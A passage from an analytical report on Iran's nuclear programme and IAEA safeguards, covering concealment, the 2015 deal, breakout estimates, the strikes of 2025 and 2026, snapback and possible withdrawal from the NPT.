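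The reply is right about the cause, but it does not answer North Korea's complaint that disarmament left Gaddafi open to attack if relations soured for any reason. The agreement had rested on an assurance that Washington no longer sought his overthrow. In April 2011 the American, British and French leaders jointly wrote that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. A government considering a similar bargain could reasonably conclude that such an assurance may not survive a change in political circumstances.

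There is much less evidence that this conclusion changed what any state did. North Korea had tested two bombs and shown visitors its centrifuge hall before the Libyan uprising began. In February 2012, four months after Gaddafi's death, it agreed to suspend nuclear tests and enrichment at Yongbyon in exchange for American food aid, though the deal collapsed within weeks. Iran was already enriching uranium to 20% before 2011. In 2015, despite Khamenei's remark about the ship, it accepted limits on its programme and shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. It kept several thousand centrifuges running. The Libyan example may have influenced that decision, but Iran had insisted on its right to enrich long before Gaddafi fell.

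Libya's example has had a clearer effect on the terms of bargaining. In April 2018 Bolton, by then Donald Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya's quick and complete handover as the model for North Korea. Pyongyang threatened to cancel the planned summit between Trump and Kim Jong Un, and Trump publicly rejected the comparison. When the two leaders met in Singapore that June, Kim promised to work towards denuclearisation but handed over nothing.

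## Iran, 2002 to 2018: undeclared sites, sanctions and the 2015 deal

Iran bought its first centrifuge designs and parts from Khan's network in 1987 and, unlike Libya, had the engineers to build on them. When an exile group exposed the programme in August 2002, the government admitted its activities bit by bit as inspectors discovered them, and kept its plants. It has said ever since that Article IV gives it the right to enrich uranium and that it has never sought a bomb. For years other governments tried inspections, negotiation and sanctions. In 2015 they settled for a deal that cut back the programme for a fixed period and let Iran keep a smaller one running.

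### Natanz and Arak

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 under the shah, an American ally. In a 1974 estimate, American intelligence analysts had "no doubt" that if countries such as India developed weapons, he would do the same, according to Treverton's *CIA Support to Policymakers* (2013). The shah was overthrown in 1979. In 1992 the revolutionary government invited IAEA inspectors to visit any site they chose, and the inspectors found nothing inconsistent with peaceful use.

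In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, revealed an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Former American officials say the US government already knew of at least some of this activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). Inspectors who visited Natanz in February 2003 found a pilot plant and, next to it, halls under construction for a far larger one.

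Building Natanz in secret did not by itself breach Iran's safeguards agreement. Under the rule then in force, Iran did not have to submit a plant's design until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. In February 2003 it accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires a government to submit the design as soon as it decides to build.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) describes the breaches, which concerned nuclear material. Iran had worked on centrifuges for 18 years and on laser enrichment for 12, and had tested both with uranium it had not reported. In 1991 it imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds, which it acknowledged only in 2003. Its scientists had also irradiated uranium in the Tehran research reactor and extracted a little plutonium from it. Some of the uranium for these experiments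 came from stocks that Iran had written off in its safeguards accounts as lost in processing.

Iran's explanations changed as the evidence came in. When 1.9 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride turned out to be missing, officials blamed leaking valves. Then swabs from a workshop in Tehran showed particles of enriched uranium, and in October 2003 officials admitted that staff had used the gas to test centrifuges there. Some of the particles were highly enriched. Iran said they had arrived on imported parts, and the IAEA later found that most of them probably had.

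Iran also planned a heavy-water reactor at Arak that could produce about a bomb's worth of plutonium a year. Iran said the reactor would make medical isotopes, but the drawings it gave the inspectors showed no hot cells, the shielded chambers in which technicians would handle such isotopes. Iran would have needed a reprocessing plant to use the plutonium in a bomb, and the Congressional Research Service knows of no evidence that it had one.

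The IAEA concluded in November 2003 that Iran had pursued a policy of concealment until the previous month. Most of the breaches involved small quantities of nuclear material, but they concerned enrichment and reprocessing. The Agency had so far found no evidence that the hidden work was part of a weapons programme.

### The weapons work that stopped in 2003

That evidence came later, much of it from other governments' intelligence services. It described the AMAD Plan, a project led by the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, which covered most of what a state needs to make an implosion bomb from highly enriched uranium. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), Iranian engineers had developed detonators that could fire within a millionth of a second of one another. Documents from the project also described how to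 fit a new spherical payload into the nose of the Shahab-3 missile.

The Agency judged that Iran had coordinated a range of work relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. Some work continued afterwards without coordination, including computer modelling of a nuclear device between 2005 and 2009. None of the work, before or after 2003, went beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills. The Agency had no credible sign of such work after 2009, and none that Iran had diverted nuclear material to it.

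Iran denied that the AMAD Plan had existed. It said that it had developed the detonators to prevent accidents with explosives, and listed five accidents, but the IAEA found that these did not fit the dates of the work and were unrelated to it. Iran also cited uses in oil wells, and the IAEA agreed that such detonators have a growing number of civilian and conventional military uses.

Iran's explanation for a building at the Parchin military complex was the weakest. Satellite images from 2000 showed a large cylinder there that matched other information about a chamber for containing test explosions. In February 2012 the IAEA asked to visit. Over the following years Iran demolished neighbouring structures, scraped the ground and renovated the building. When IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano entered it in September 2015, the cylinder was gone. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals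 for making explosives, but the IAEA's samples contained no trace of them.

American intelligence agencies had reached a similar view of the timing in a National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007. They judged with high confidence that Iranian military bodies had worked on nuclear weapons under government direction until the autumn of 2003 and then halted. This reversed their 2005 estimate that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons.

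The halt reported in the 2007 estimate applied to weapon design and secret uranium work, not to the declared enrichment at Natanz. A footnote made this clear, but the public took the estimate to mean that the danger had passed. Two of the bodies involved, the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council, had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole weapons programme. The agencies thought that Iran had stopped mainly because of the pressure that followed its exposure. They also judged that it was at least hedging, which means keeping the ability to build a bomb quickly without building one. Treverton, who reviewed the episode for the CIA, found that later information tended to confirm the main conclusion.

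Iran's flat denial is not credible, since during the IAEA's inquiry it confirmed a significant part of the information about the organisations involved. It is harder to say how firmly its leaders had decided to build weapons. In January 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive from a warehouse in Tehran, and Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said that it contained plans for five warheads. Iran called the archive a fabrication. Most Western specialists who have examined the papers believe the plans are genuine. If they are, Iran had intended to build a small arsenal and not merely to learn how. The day after Netanyahu's presentation, an IAEA (2018) statement repeated the conclusions of 2015.

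### Two years to a finding

The Board could have found Iran in non-compliance in November 2003, when it had the inspectors' full list of breaches. It waited because the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany had made a deal in Tehran in October. Iran would cooperate with the IAEA, sign the Additional Protocol and suspend enrichment. In return, the ministers said that the Board should be able to resolve the matter itself. Goldschmidt (2009) says in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that this was understood as a promise not to seek a referral that month.

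Because the Europeans had held back the referral, they could use it as a threat in negotiations. They demanded "objective guarantees" that Iran would not misuse its programme and urged it to give up enrichment eventually, according to an issue brief by Anna Langenbach. Iran, however, regarded the suspension as voluntary and temporary. It continued some of the work, agreed to a stricter suspension in November 2004, and resumed converting uranium in August 2005 under its new president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad.

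On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. The resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), relies on breaches detailed in the November 2003 report. The legal case had therefore been ready for 22 months, but Iran was no longer willing to keep its plants idle. This gave some support to the Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' (2005) complaint that the vote resulted from pressure by certain powers. Politics determined when the Board acted, but Iran had certainly committed the breaches.

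Iran later argued that its referral had no legal basis because the inspectors had never found it in "non-compliance". Goldschmidt answers that the inspectors' report on Libya did not use the term either. Both reports described breaches of the "obligation to comply", which means the same thing.

The September resolution set no date for a referral, and Russia and China abstained on it. In January 2006 Iran announced that it would resume centrifuge research at Natanz. On 4 February the Board voted by 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. This time Russia and China voted in favour, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* describes winning them over as a major Western aim. The February resolution delayed any Security Council action for at least a month to allow more diplomacy. In response, Iran stopped applying the Additional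 Protocol.

### Sanctions, Fordow and more centrifuges

Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council adopted six resolutions on Iran. They required it to suspend enrichment and work on the Arak reactor, ratify the Additional Protocol, return to modified Code 3.1 and cooperate fully with the IAEA's investigation. The Board had asked for suspension only as a voluntary step to build confidence, but the Council made it a legal duty. Iran replied that no one could take away its rights under Article IV and defied most of the demands.

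The first resolution, in July 2006, imposed no penalties. In December the Council banned the supply of enrichment and missile technology to Iran and froze the assets of people and firms involved in the programme. Later resolutions barred Iran from exporting arms, restricted its banks and, in June 2010, banned other states from selling it heavy weapons. Russia and China voted for all six resolutions after weakening most of them.

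In March 2007 Iran announced that it would go back to the old 180-day rule for reporting new plants, although a safeguards agreement does not let a state change such arrangements alone. It may have done this to avoid reporting a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. The American, British and French leaders revealed the plant on 25 September 2009. Iran had told the IAEA about it four days earlier, probably because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. The Board called Iran's failure to report the plant "inconsistent with" its obligations, but did not make a new finding of non-compliance.

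Fordow's size made the peaceful explanation hard to believe. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, and one of Iran's basic centrifuges did slightly less than one unit a year. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, which would have needed some forty years to enrich the fuel that a large power reactor uses in a year. But with low-enriched uranium from Natanz as feed, they could have produced enough material for one or two bombs a year.

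Iran kept expanding its enrichment program under sanctions. It had linked its first 164 centrifuges at Natanz by early 2006 and had several thousand running by 2009. By late 2013 it had installed about 19,000 at Natanz and Fordow, and some 10,000 of them were enriching uranium. In 2010 it began enriching to almost 20%, saying that the Tehran research reactor needed new fuel. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, delayed the work by wrecking perhaps a thousand centrifuges, but Iran replaced them.

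The sanctions that hurt Iran most came from outside the Council. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for the oil. Iran's oil exports fell by about half. Hassan Rouhani, who had led the nuclear talks in 2003, won the presidency in June 2013 after promising to end the country's isolation.

The economic damage helps to explain why Iran negotiated seriously, though it had kept enriching uranium through a year of the harshest sanctions. Washington had also changed its position, and in secret talks in Oman, American diplomats indicated that a final settlement could include some enrichment in Iran. Under an interim agreement reached in November 2013, Iran stopped enriching above 5% and diluted or converted its 20% stock in exchange for limited sanctions relief.

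### What the 2015 deal limited

Iran, the five nuclear-weapon states and Germany concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Vienna on 14 July 2015. It took full effect on 16 January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had removed the excess equipment and uranium.

| Subject | Before the talks | Under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Almost 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
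| Low-enriched stockpile | About 10 tonnes | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, or about 200 kg of uranium | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | About 10,000 | 5,060 basic machines at Natanz | 10 years |
| Fordow | Enriching to almost 20% | No uranium on the site | 15 years |
| Reprocessing | None known | Forbidden | 15 years |
| Making of centrifuge rotors | Little monitoring | IAEA surveillance | 20 years |
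| Uranium mills | No routine checks | IAEA monitoring | 25 years |

Iran also removed the core of the unfinished Arak reactor and filled it with concrete. It agreed to rebuild the reactor to a design unsuited to making weapons-grade plutonium and to send its used fuel abroad.

The negotiators designed the limits on uranium around breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials put it at two to three months before the deal and at a year or more under it. A rough calculation supports both figures. Producing one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units. In 2013 Iran's 10,000 working centrifuges could do about 9,000 units a year, and they could start from tonnes of uranium already enriched to 3.5%. Iran had enough of this uranium to extract only the most accessible U-235 and leave the rest,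 which cut the work to about 1,500 units, or two months.

The 5,060 centrifuges allowed under the deal could do about 4,500 units of enrichment work a year. The permitted stockpile of enriched uranium was too small to make one bomb and would have saved only about 900 units of the work needed, leaving roughly a year's work. Halving the number of centrifuges would have achieved much less if Iran had kept its existing stockpile.

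The one-year figure depended on assumptions. Iran was allowed to keep about 1,000 more powerful centrifuges in storage under IAEA seal, and critics argued that it could reinstall them within months and cut the time considerably. On the other hand, the figure did not include the time needed to make a working weapon once a state had enough uranium.

### Inspections and hidden plants

Breakout time covers only plants that inspectors know about. According to the 2007 American estimate, Iran would probably use secret sites if it decided to make bomb material, and it had started both Natanz and Fordow in secret. The deal therefore extended monitoring to the whole chain of production. Inspectors could follow uranium from the mill and centrifuge rotors from the factory, so Iran would have had to duplicate every stage to supply a hidden plant. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and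 modified Code 3.1 again, and instruments at Natanz measured the enrichment level continuously.

If the IAEA suspected activity somewhere else and Iran would not let inspectors in, the two had 14 days to settle the matter. A Joint Commission of the participants then had seven days to decide what Iran must do, by five votes out of eight, and Iran had three days to comply. The United States, the European Union and the three European governments together had five votes, so Russia and China could not block a decision against Iran. The process could take 24 days, which is too short to clean every trace of uranium from a building, as environmental sampling has often shown, but might be long enough to remove evidence of work with explosives or computers.

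The other gap was weapon design, because the IAEA's remit is nuclear material. The deal banned specific activities, such as computer modelling of a nuclear explosive, but did not specify how anyone would check for them.

### How snapback worked

Security Council Resolution 2231, adopted on 20 July 2015, ended the earlier UN sanctions once the deal took effect. Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto the return of sanctions if Iran cheated. The resolution therefore included a "snapback" procedure. After a complaint of a serious violation, the sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto such a resolution.

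Any participant could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The old sanctions then returned automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. The United States, Britain or France could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, however Russia and China voted.

Snapback had two weaknesses as a deterrent. It could only restore all the sanctions at once, which was too severe for a minor breach. Iran had also stated in the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its own commitments, so using the penalty would probably end the agreement it was meant to enforce. The power was due to lapse in October 2025, ten years after the participants formally adopted the deal, and the three European governments invoked it in August 2025.

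Iran had no comparable protection. The American sanctions on oil buyers and banks mattered most to its economy, and a president could bring them back without a vote. Iran could complain to the Joint Commission, and if that failed it could reduce its own compliance. The deal was a political commitment, not a treaty approved by the US Senate, so a later president could abandon it without asking Congress.

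### The arguments over the deal

Supporters of the deal pointed out that demands for zero enrichment had not stopped Iran from going from 164 centrifuges to 19,000. In 2005 Iranian negotiators had offered to limit the first stage at Natanz to 3,000, but the Europeans insisted on none and refused. Ten years later they accepted 5,060 and regarded it as a success. Supporters argued that an ideal agreement had never been available, and that a year's warning gave other governments time to respond with sanctions or, if necessary, force.

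The most serious objection to the deal was that its limits expired. Iran could obey every rule, rebuild its economy and then lawfully expand its nuclear programme. President Barack Obama, whose government negotiated the deal, conceded in April 2015 that by about the thirteenth year breakout time might shrink almost to zero. Defenders replied that Iran's promise never to seek a weapon had no end date and that its safeguards agreement would continue, but Iran had broken that agreement before. The strongest form of their reply is that fifteen years might bring a different government or a second agreement, though nothing in the text guaranteed either.

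Critics also objected that the Board closed its inquiry into past weapons work in December 2015, a month before sanctions relief began. Iran Watch's *Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work* found that for most of the 12 issues the IAEA had merely repeated its 2011 evidence, because Iran had disclosed so little. Supporters thought that getting a confession was not worth losing the limits on enrichment. But an honest account of the old programme would have shown inspectors which people, workshops and equipment to check, and the uranium traces they later found at undeclared sites show that they lacked this information. Other critics complained that the deal did not restrict Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. These were real concerns, but including them would have led Iran to demand more in return.

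### Iran's compliance up to May 2018

The IAEA's quarterly reports showed Iran keeping to the main limits. In 2016 Iran's stock of heavy water twice rose slightly above the agreed 130 tonnes, and Iran shipped the excess abroad. In May 2018 Iran held about 124 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, under the limit of just over 200. The Congressional Research Service states that Iran complied, and the other participants continued to say so in official statements until July 2019.

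This record covers less than two and a half years, when Iran was receiving the deal's benefits and inspectors were watching closely. It is good evidence that the limits were workable and that the IAEA could verify them, but it can't show what Iran would have done in 2031, and the critics objected mainly to what might happen in those later years.

Donald Trump's administration certified Iran's compliance twice in 2017. That October Trump refused to certify it again, arguing mainly that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up. He asked the Europeans to help him extend the deal's nuclear limits and add restrictions on Iran's missiles, but the talks failed. On 8 May 2018 he announced that the United States was leaving the deal and would reimpose its sanctions.

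## Iran since 2018: enrichment to 60%, two wars and the threat to withdraw

For a year after Trump abandoned the 2015 deal, Iran kept to its limits while the Europeans looked for ways to save the country's trade. None worked, because few companies would risk their American business for Iranian contracts. In the spring of 2019 Washington stopped exempting the last big buyers of Iranian oil from sanctions, and on 8 May President Rouhani announced that Iran would start dropping its commitments. He cited the passage of the deal in which Iran had reserved the right to do so if sanctions returned. Britain, France and Germany rejected his argument, but the Congressional Research Service quotes a US statement that the deal's terms allowed Iran to stop meeting its commitments once Washington had reimposed sanctions.

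### From 3.67% to 60%

In July 2019 Iran passed the limits on its uranium stock and on the level of enrichment. That November it resumed enriching at Fordow, and in January 2020, days after an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani, it dropped the limit on centrifuges. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the old weapons project, and within days parliament passed a law that ordered enrichment to 20%, and a cut in inspections if other governments did not ease sanctions. Iran reached 20% in January 2021. On 11 April an explosion, which Iran blamed on Israel, cut the power at Natanz, and within a week Iran was enriching to 60%. No other non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty was producing uranium at that level.

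Joe Biden's government spent 2021 and 2022 negotiating a return to the deal. The talks failed, partly because Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would withdraw from it, which no president could give. Iran also wanted the IAEA to close an inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared sites.

After the IAEA's Board passed a resolution criticising Iran in November 2024, Iran responded by starting to feed uranium gas into several thousand advanced centrifuges. The Agency estimated that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% rose from about 182 kilograms in October 2024 to 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025.

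This enrichment broke the 2015 deal, which the United States had already left, but it did not by itself break the NPT, because neither the treaty nor Iran's safeguards agreement caps the enrichment level. Iran said it needed 60% enriched uranium to make medical isotopes, but that use could account for only a few kilograms.

### Why 60% is most of the way to a weapon

Enrichment takes less and less effort as the U-238 is removed. Measured in separative work, reaching 20% takes about nine-tenths of the effort needed to reach 90%, and reaching 60% takes about 98%.

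A plant needs about 60 units of separative work to make one significant quantity from uranium enriched to 60%, if it leaves 20% U-235 in the waste, compared with about 5,400 from natural uranium. The 2015 deal permitted 5,060 basic centrifuges, which would have needed roughly a year to make that amount under the deal's limits. Starting from 60%, the same machines could in principle do it in five days. A real plant would take longer, because its operators would have to rearrange and refill the machines.

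The last verified stock, 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, contained about 265 kilograms of U-235. That is 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kilograms each, which is the basis for the common statement that Iran had enough for ten bombs. This count includes all the U-235 in the stock, but further enrichment would leave some of it in the waste. If the waste were 20% U-235, the stock would yield about 252 kilograms of 90% uranium, or nine significant quantities. A state could also make a cruder and heavier bomb directly from 60% uranium.

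Before uranium gas can be used in a weapon, technicians have to convert it into metal and shape it, and engineers have to build the explosive system around it. Iran has made some natural and enriched uranium metal but, according to IAEA reports, then stopped.

### What the inspectors could no longer see

Iran reduced IAEA monitoring of its programme in stages. On 23 February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, the modified Code 3.1 and the extra monitoring under the 2015 deal. A temporary arrangement left cameras running in the centrifuge workshops, but Iran was to keep the recordings until sanctions ended. After an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj that June, Iran removed the cameras there and kept inspectors out of the site until December. In June 2022, after the Board criticised it over the uranium traces, Iran had the Agency remove all the monitoring equipment installed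 for the deal.

Inspectors call an unbroken record of this kind "continuity of knowledge". If a camera or seal has covered a stock since the last measurement, they do not have to measure it again. Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts its workshops made after February 2021, and the IAEA says it cannot restore that part of the record.

Until June 2025 inspectors counted the uranium at Iran's declared plants almost daily. In early 2023 they found that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges at Fordow differently from its declared design, and that particles there were enriched to as much as 83.7%. Iran accepted more frequent inspections, and the Agency closed the question of the particles after hearing Iran's explanation. But in September 2023 Iran excluded about a third of the most experienced group of inspectors, using its right to object to individual inspectors.

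### The traces and the finding of June 2025

The finding that led to Iran's referral concerned man-made uranium particles, not uranium enriched to 60%. From 2019 the IAEA reported these particles at three places Iran had never declared. According to the Associated Press, Western officials suspect the particles are evidence of the weapons programme that ended in 2003. The Agency closed its questions about one site in 2023, after Iran offered a possible explanation. Iran said it had exhausted its efforts to find the origin of the particles at the other two sites, and suggested that saboteurs might have contaminated those sites.

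A second discrepancy concerned uranium metal. In 2022 inspectors measured material that Iran had sent from a Tehran laboratory to be dissolved, and the amount did not match Iran's records. In February 2024 Iran submitted corrected accounts, implying that its 2003–2004 declaration had understated the laboratory's uranium. It withdrew the corrections that October, reopening the discrepancy.

On 31 May 2025 Grossi reported that Iran had repeatedly failed to give technically credible answers and had tried to clean up the sites. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. It postponed the referral to give Iran what the United States and the three European governments called a "final opportunity" to cooperate.

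The finding was about work some twenty years old, as Iran could fairly say, but a state that has used undeclared uranium has to show where that uranium is now, and Iran had not. Iran responded on the day of the finding by telling the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Under modified Code 3.1, it should have reported the plant when it decided to build it. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June.

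### The twelve-day war and the return of sanctions

Israel began bombing Iran that morning. American aircraft and submarines struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on the night of 21–22 June, and the fighting stopped on 24 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running. Israel had been preparing for months, so the Board's vote can hardly have caused the attack, although many Iranians believe it did.

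The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and Iran's Supreme National Security Council took control of any reporting on the bombed sites. Inspectors later visited some undamaged facilities.

Britain, France and Germany had told Iran that they would restore UN sanctions unless it reached a satisfactory settlement, and on 28 August they invoked snapback. They were still participants in the deal, unlike the United States when it tried to do the same in 2020. Most Security Council members had held that the United States lost that right by leaving the deal in 2018.

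Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, announced an agreement in Cairo on 10 September. It set out procedures for inspecting every facility, including the bombed ones, but inspectors did not get into those. On 19 September a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four votes out of fifteen, too few to pass even without a Western veto. A Russian and Chinese draft to allow more time failed a week later, and the old sanctions returned on 27 September.

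China, Russia and Iran argue that the snapback was void because the Europeans had stopped keeping their side of the deal and had skipped its procedure for settling disputes. The Europeans answer that they spent years trying to settle the dispute. Most Council members treat the sanctions as in force, but Russia and China do not, and Iran says it has no obligations under resolutions that ended in January 2016.

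On 20 November 2025 the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's compliance with those resolutions. The same day, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. On 2 February 2026 it told the Agency that threats of further attack made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

### The war of 2026 and the referral

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and their strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Assembly of Experts, a body of clerics, chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him on 8 March. The IAEA stopped almost all its work in Iran. Later in March, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026), members of parliament filed a fast-track bill to leave the NPT.

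A ceasefire followed in April. In June the two governments signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to resume, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspections did not resume at the bombed sites. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. In early September American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers, and Iran fired at American targets in Jordan.

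The Board referred Iran to the Security Council that week, on 9 September, by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger voting against. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the resolution cited the June 2025 finding and a June 2026 text that told Iran to declare its remaining uranium and let inspectors verify it.

The referral had little effect, because Russia and China would veto new sanctions and Western governments considered the old ones already restored. The Board may still have been right to make it, since the Statute requires a report and the Board had waited fifteen months. Waiting longer would have suggested that a state can avoid referral by keeping inspectors out.

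In its next report, sent to members on 13 November, the IAEA stated that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared nuclear material, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The inspectors lacked the information to rule out diversion, but they had not found that Iran diverted anything. Under the standard safeguards agreement, being unable to rule out diversion is itself a ground for referral, and the Board had used the same ground against North Korea in 1993.

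Asharq Al-Awsat, a London-based Arabic newspaper, gives further details from the report, including the size of the lower-enriched stock. These details and the Agency's earlier findings show how little the Agency could verify.

| Item | Last solid information | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 440.9 kg, June 2025 | Unverified; the IAEA believes over 200 kg is at one site |
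| Uranium at lower enrichment | 8,599.6 kg, June 2025 | Location unverified |
| Natanz and Fordow | Inspected until June 2025 | Badly damaged; no visits since |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared on 12 June 2025 | Exact location and contents unknown |
| Centrifuges and parts in workshops | February 2021 | Number unknown |
| Bushehr nuclear power station | Inspected in September 2026 | Still under inspection |

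Grossi believes that much of the 60% uranium is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Diplomats think the enrichment plant that Iran declared only in 2025 is in the same tunnels, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but a senior diplomat said its location was still unknown. If Grossi and the diplomats who place the plant at Isfahan are right, some of the 60% uranium may be next to a plant designed to enrich it. Araghchi said in March that the uranium was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. The US Director of National Intelligence testified that month that Iran had not resumed enrichment. Inspectors have not been able to check either statement.

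### The review conference

The treaty's members held their review conference in New York that spring, weeks after the ceasefire began. Diplomats told Arms Control Today that it failed because the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran that Iran would not accept. Members adopt a final document only by consensus, so the dispute also blocked the rest of the text, including whatever they had agreed on disarmament, safeguards and withdrawal.

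The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also ended without an agreed final text. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the text over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops had occupied.

The treaty does not depend on these documents, so its members' obligations did not change, but the members became less able to judge a breach together. The Congressional Research Service points out that the NPT has no procedure for deciding whether a member has violated it, and that a review conference is one place where members could decide this. Under the consensus rule, they could do so only if the accused state agreed.

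### Did membership make Iran a target?

Iranian officials say that their country joined the treaty, accepted inspections and was bombed anyway. Esmail Baghaei, the foreign ministry's spokesman, told reporters on 4 October that Iran had been a fully compliant member since 1970 and had suffered military attack and the murder of its scientists, according to Sputnik Iran, the Russian state agency's Persian service. Mohammad Eslami, who runs the nuclear programme, said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes. He also said that Iran had built plants underground because of the threat of such attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

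The claim of full compliance is false. Iran hid enrichment work for 18 years, and the Board has found it in non-compliance twice. But Iran can still object to being bombed. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's inspected reactor in 1981, and the United States voted in favour. The Council has passed no such resolution on the strikes against Iran, and the United States could veto one. Grossi has said, without naming the attackers, that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further than Grossi on 1 December, calling the February attack a "clear miscalculation" (The National, *US decision to attack Iran a 'clear miscalculation', says Guterres*, 2026).

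Iran also accuses Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel, and argues that inspections during a war would gather intelligence for the next attack. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, a commentary sympathetic to Iran, makes both charges but offers no evidence for the first. Western governments had learned of Natanz and Fordow from sources other than the inspectors. The second charge is more serious because the governments that bombed Iran receive the Agency's reports. If an inspector reported that 200 kilograms of uranium had survived in a particular tunnel, those governments could use the report to decide whether to bomb it again.

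Western governments reply that Iran is choosing to keep inspectors out. At the Board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" and said that no technical reason prevented inspectors from reaching the sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran answers that the safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. This is true, but the Agency says the agreement requires a prompt special report on bombed material, and Iran could write one without letting inspectors in. Inspectors also went to Bushehr in September while Iranian and American forces were still clashing at sea.

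Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, said that holding Iran responsible for the lost monitoring blamed the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). He is right that the strikes caused the first interruption, but Iran is responsible for much of what has happened since. Its fear of another attack is reasonable, since the American president has repeatedly threatened one. Iran could reduce that danger by accounting for the uranium in stages, roughly as Grossi proposed in November.

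Iranians who want to leave the treaty conclude that membership offers no protection. The NPT has never included a guarantee against conventional attack, but no evidence shows that leaving would make Iran safer. North Korea survived its withdrawal, but it had artillery in range of Seoul and China as a neighbour. Iran's air defences have failed twice, and the country would be most vulnerable in the months between giving notice and having a usable bomb.

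### Does Iran have grounds to leave?

Article X allows a state to withdraw if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Iran's case for withdrawal is much stronger than North Korea's was. The United States, a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, and Israel, which never joined it, have bombed Iran's declared nuclear plants and killed its head of state. The attackers have themselves linked these events to the treaty's subject, and Trump has said that the war in which the head of state was killed was meant to stop Iran getting a nuclear weapon.

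The main objection is that Iran helped to cause these events. Under the general law of treaties, a state cannot leave an agreement because of changed circumstances that its own breach caused. But that rule covers a different ground for leaving. Article X has no such rule, and the members never adopted Germany's proposal to add a similar one. It is also doubtful that unexplained uranium traces make Iran responsible for an air war against it.

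Iran could therefore probably leave the treaty lawfully by giving three months' notice. It has no earlier notice to revive, as North Korea claimed to have, so it would remain bound during those months.

The harder dispute would be over what still bound Iran after withdrawal. The resolutions that snapback restored order it to suspend enrichment and cooperate with the IAEA. Council orders do not depend on NPT membership, and under the UN Charter they override other treaties. If snapback was valid, Iran would therefore still have to comply after leaving the treaty. Russia and China reject snapback's validity, so the Council could not enforce the resolutions. Withdrawal would in any case end the safeguards agreement, and with it the legal basis for inspections at Bushehr. Russia supplies that station's fuel, but it and the other main nuclear exporters have agreed in principle to sell only to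 states that accept full safeguards.

### The threat to withdraw

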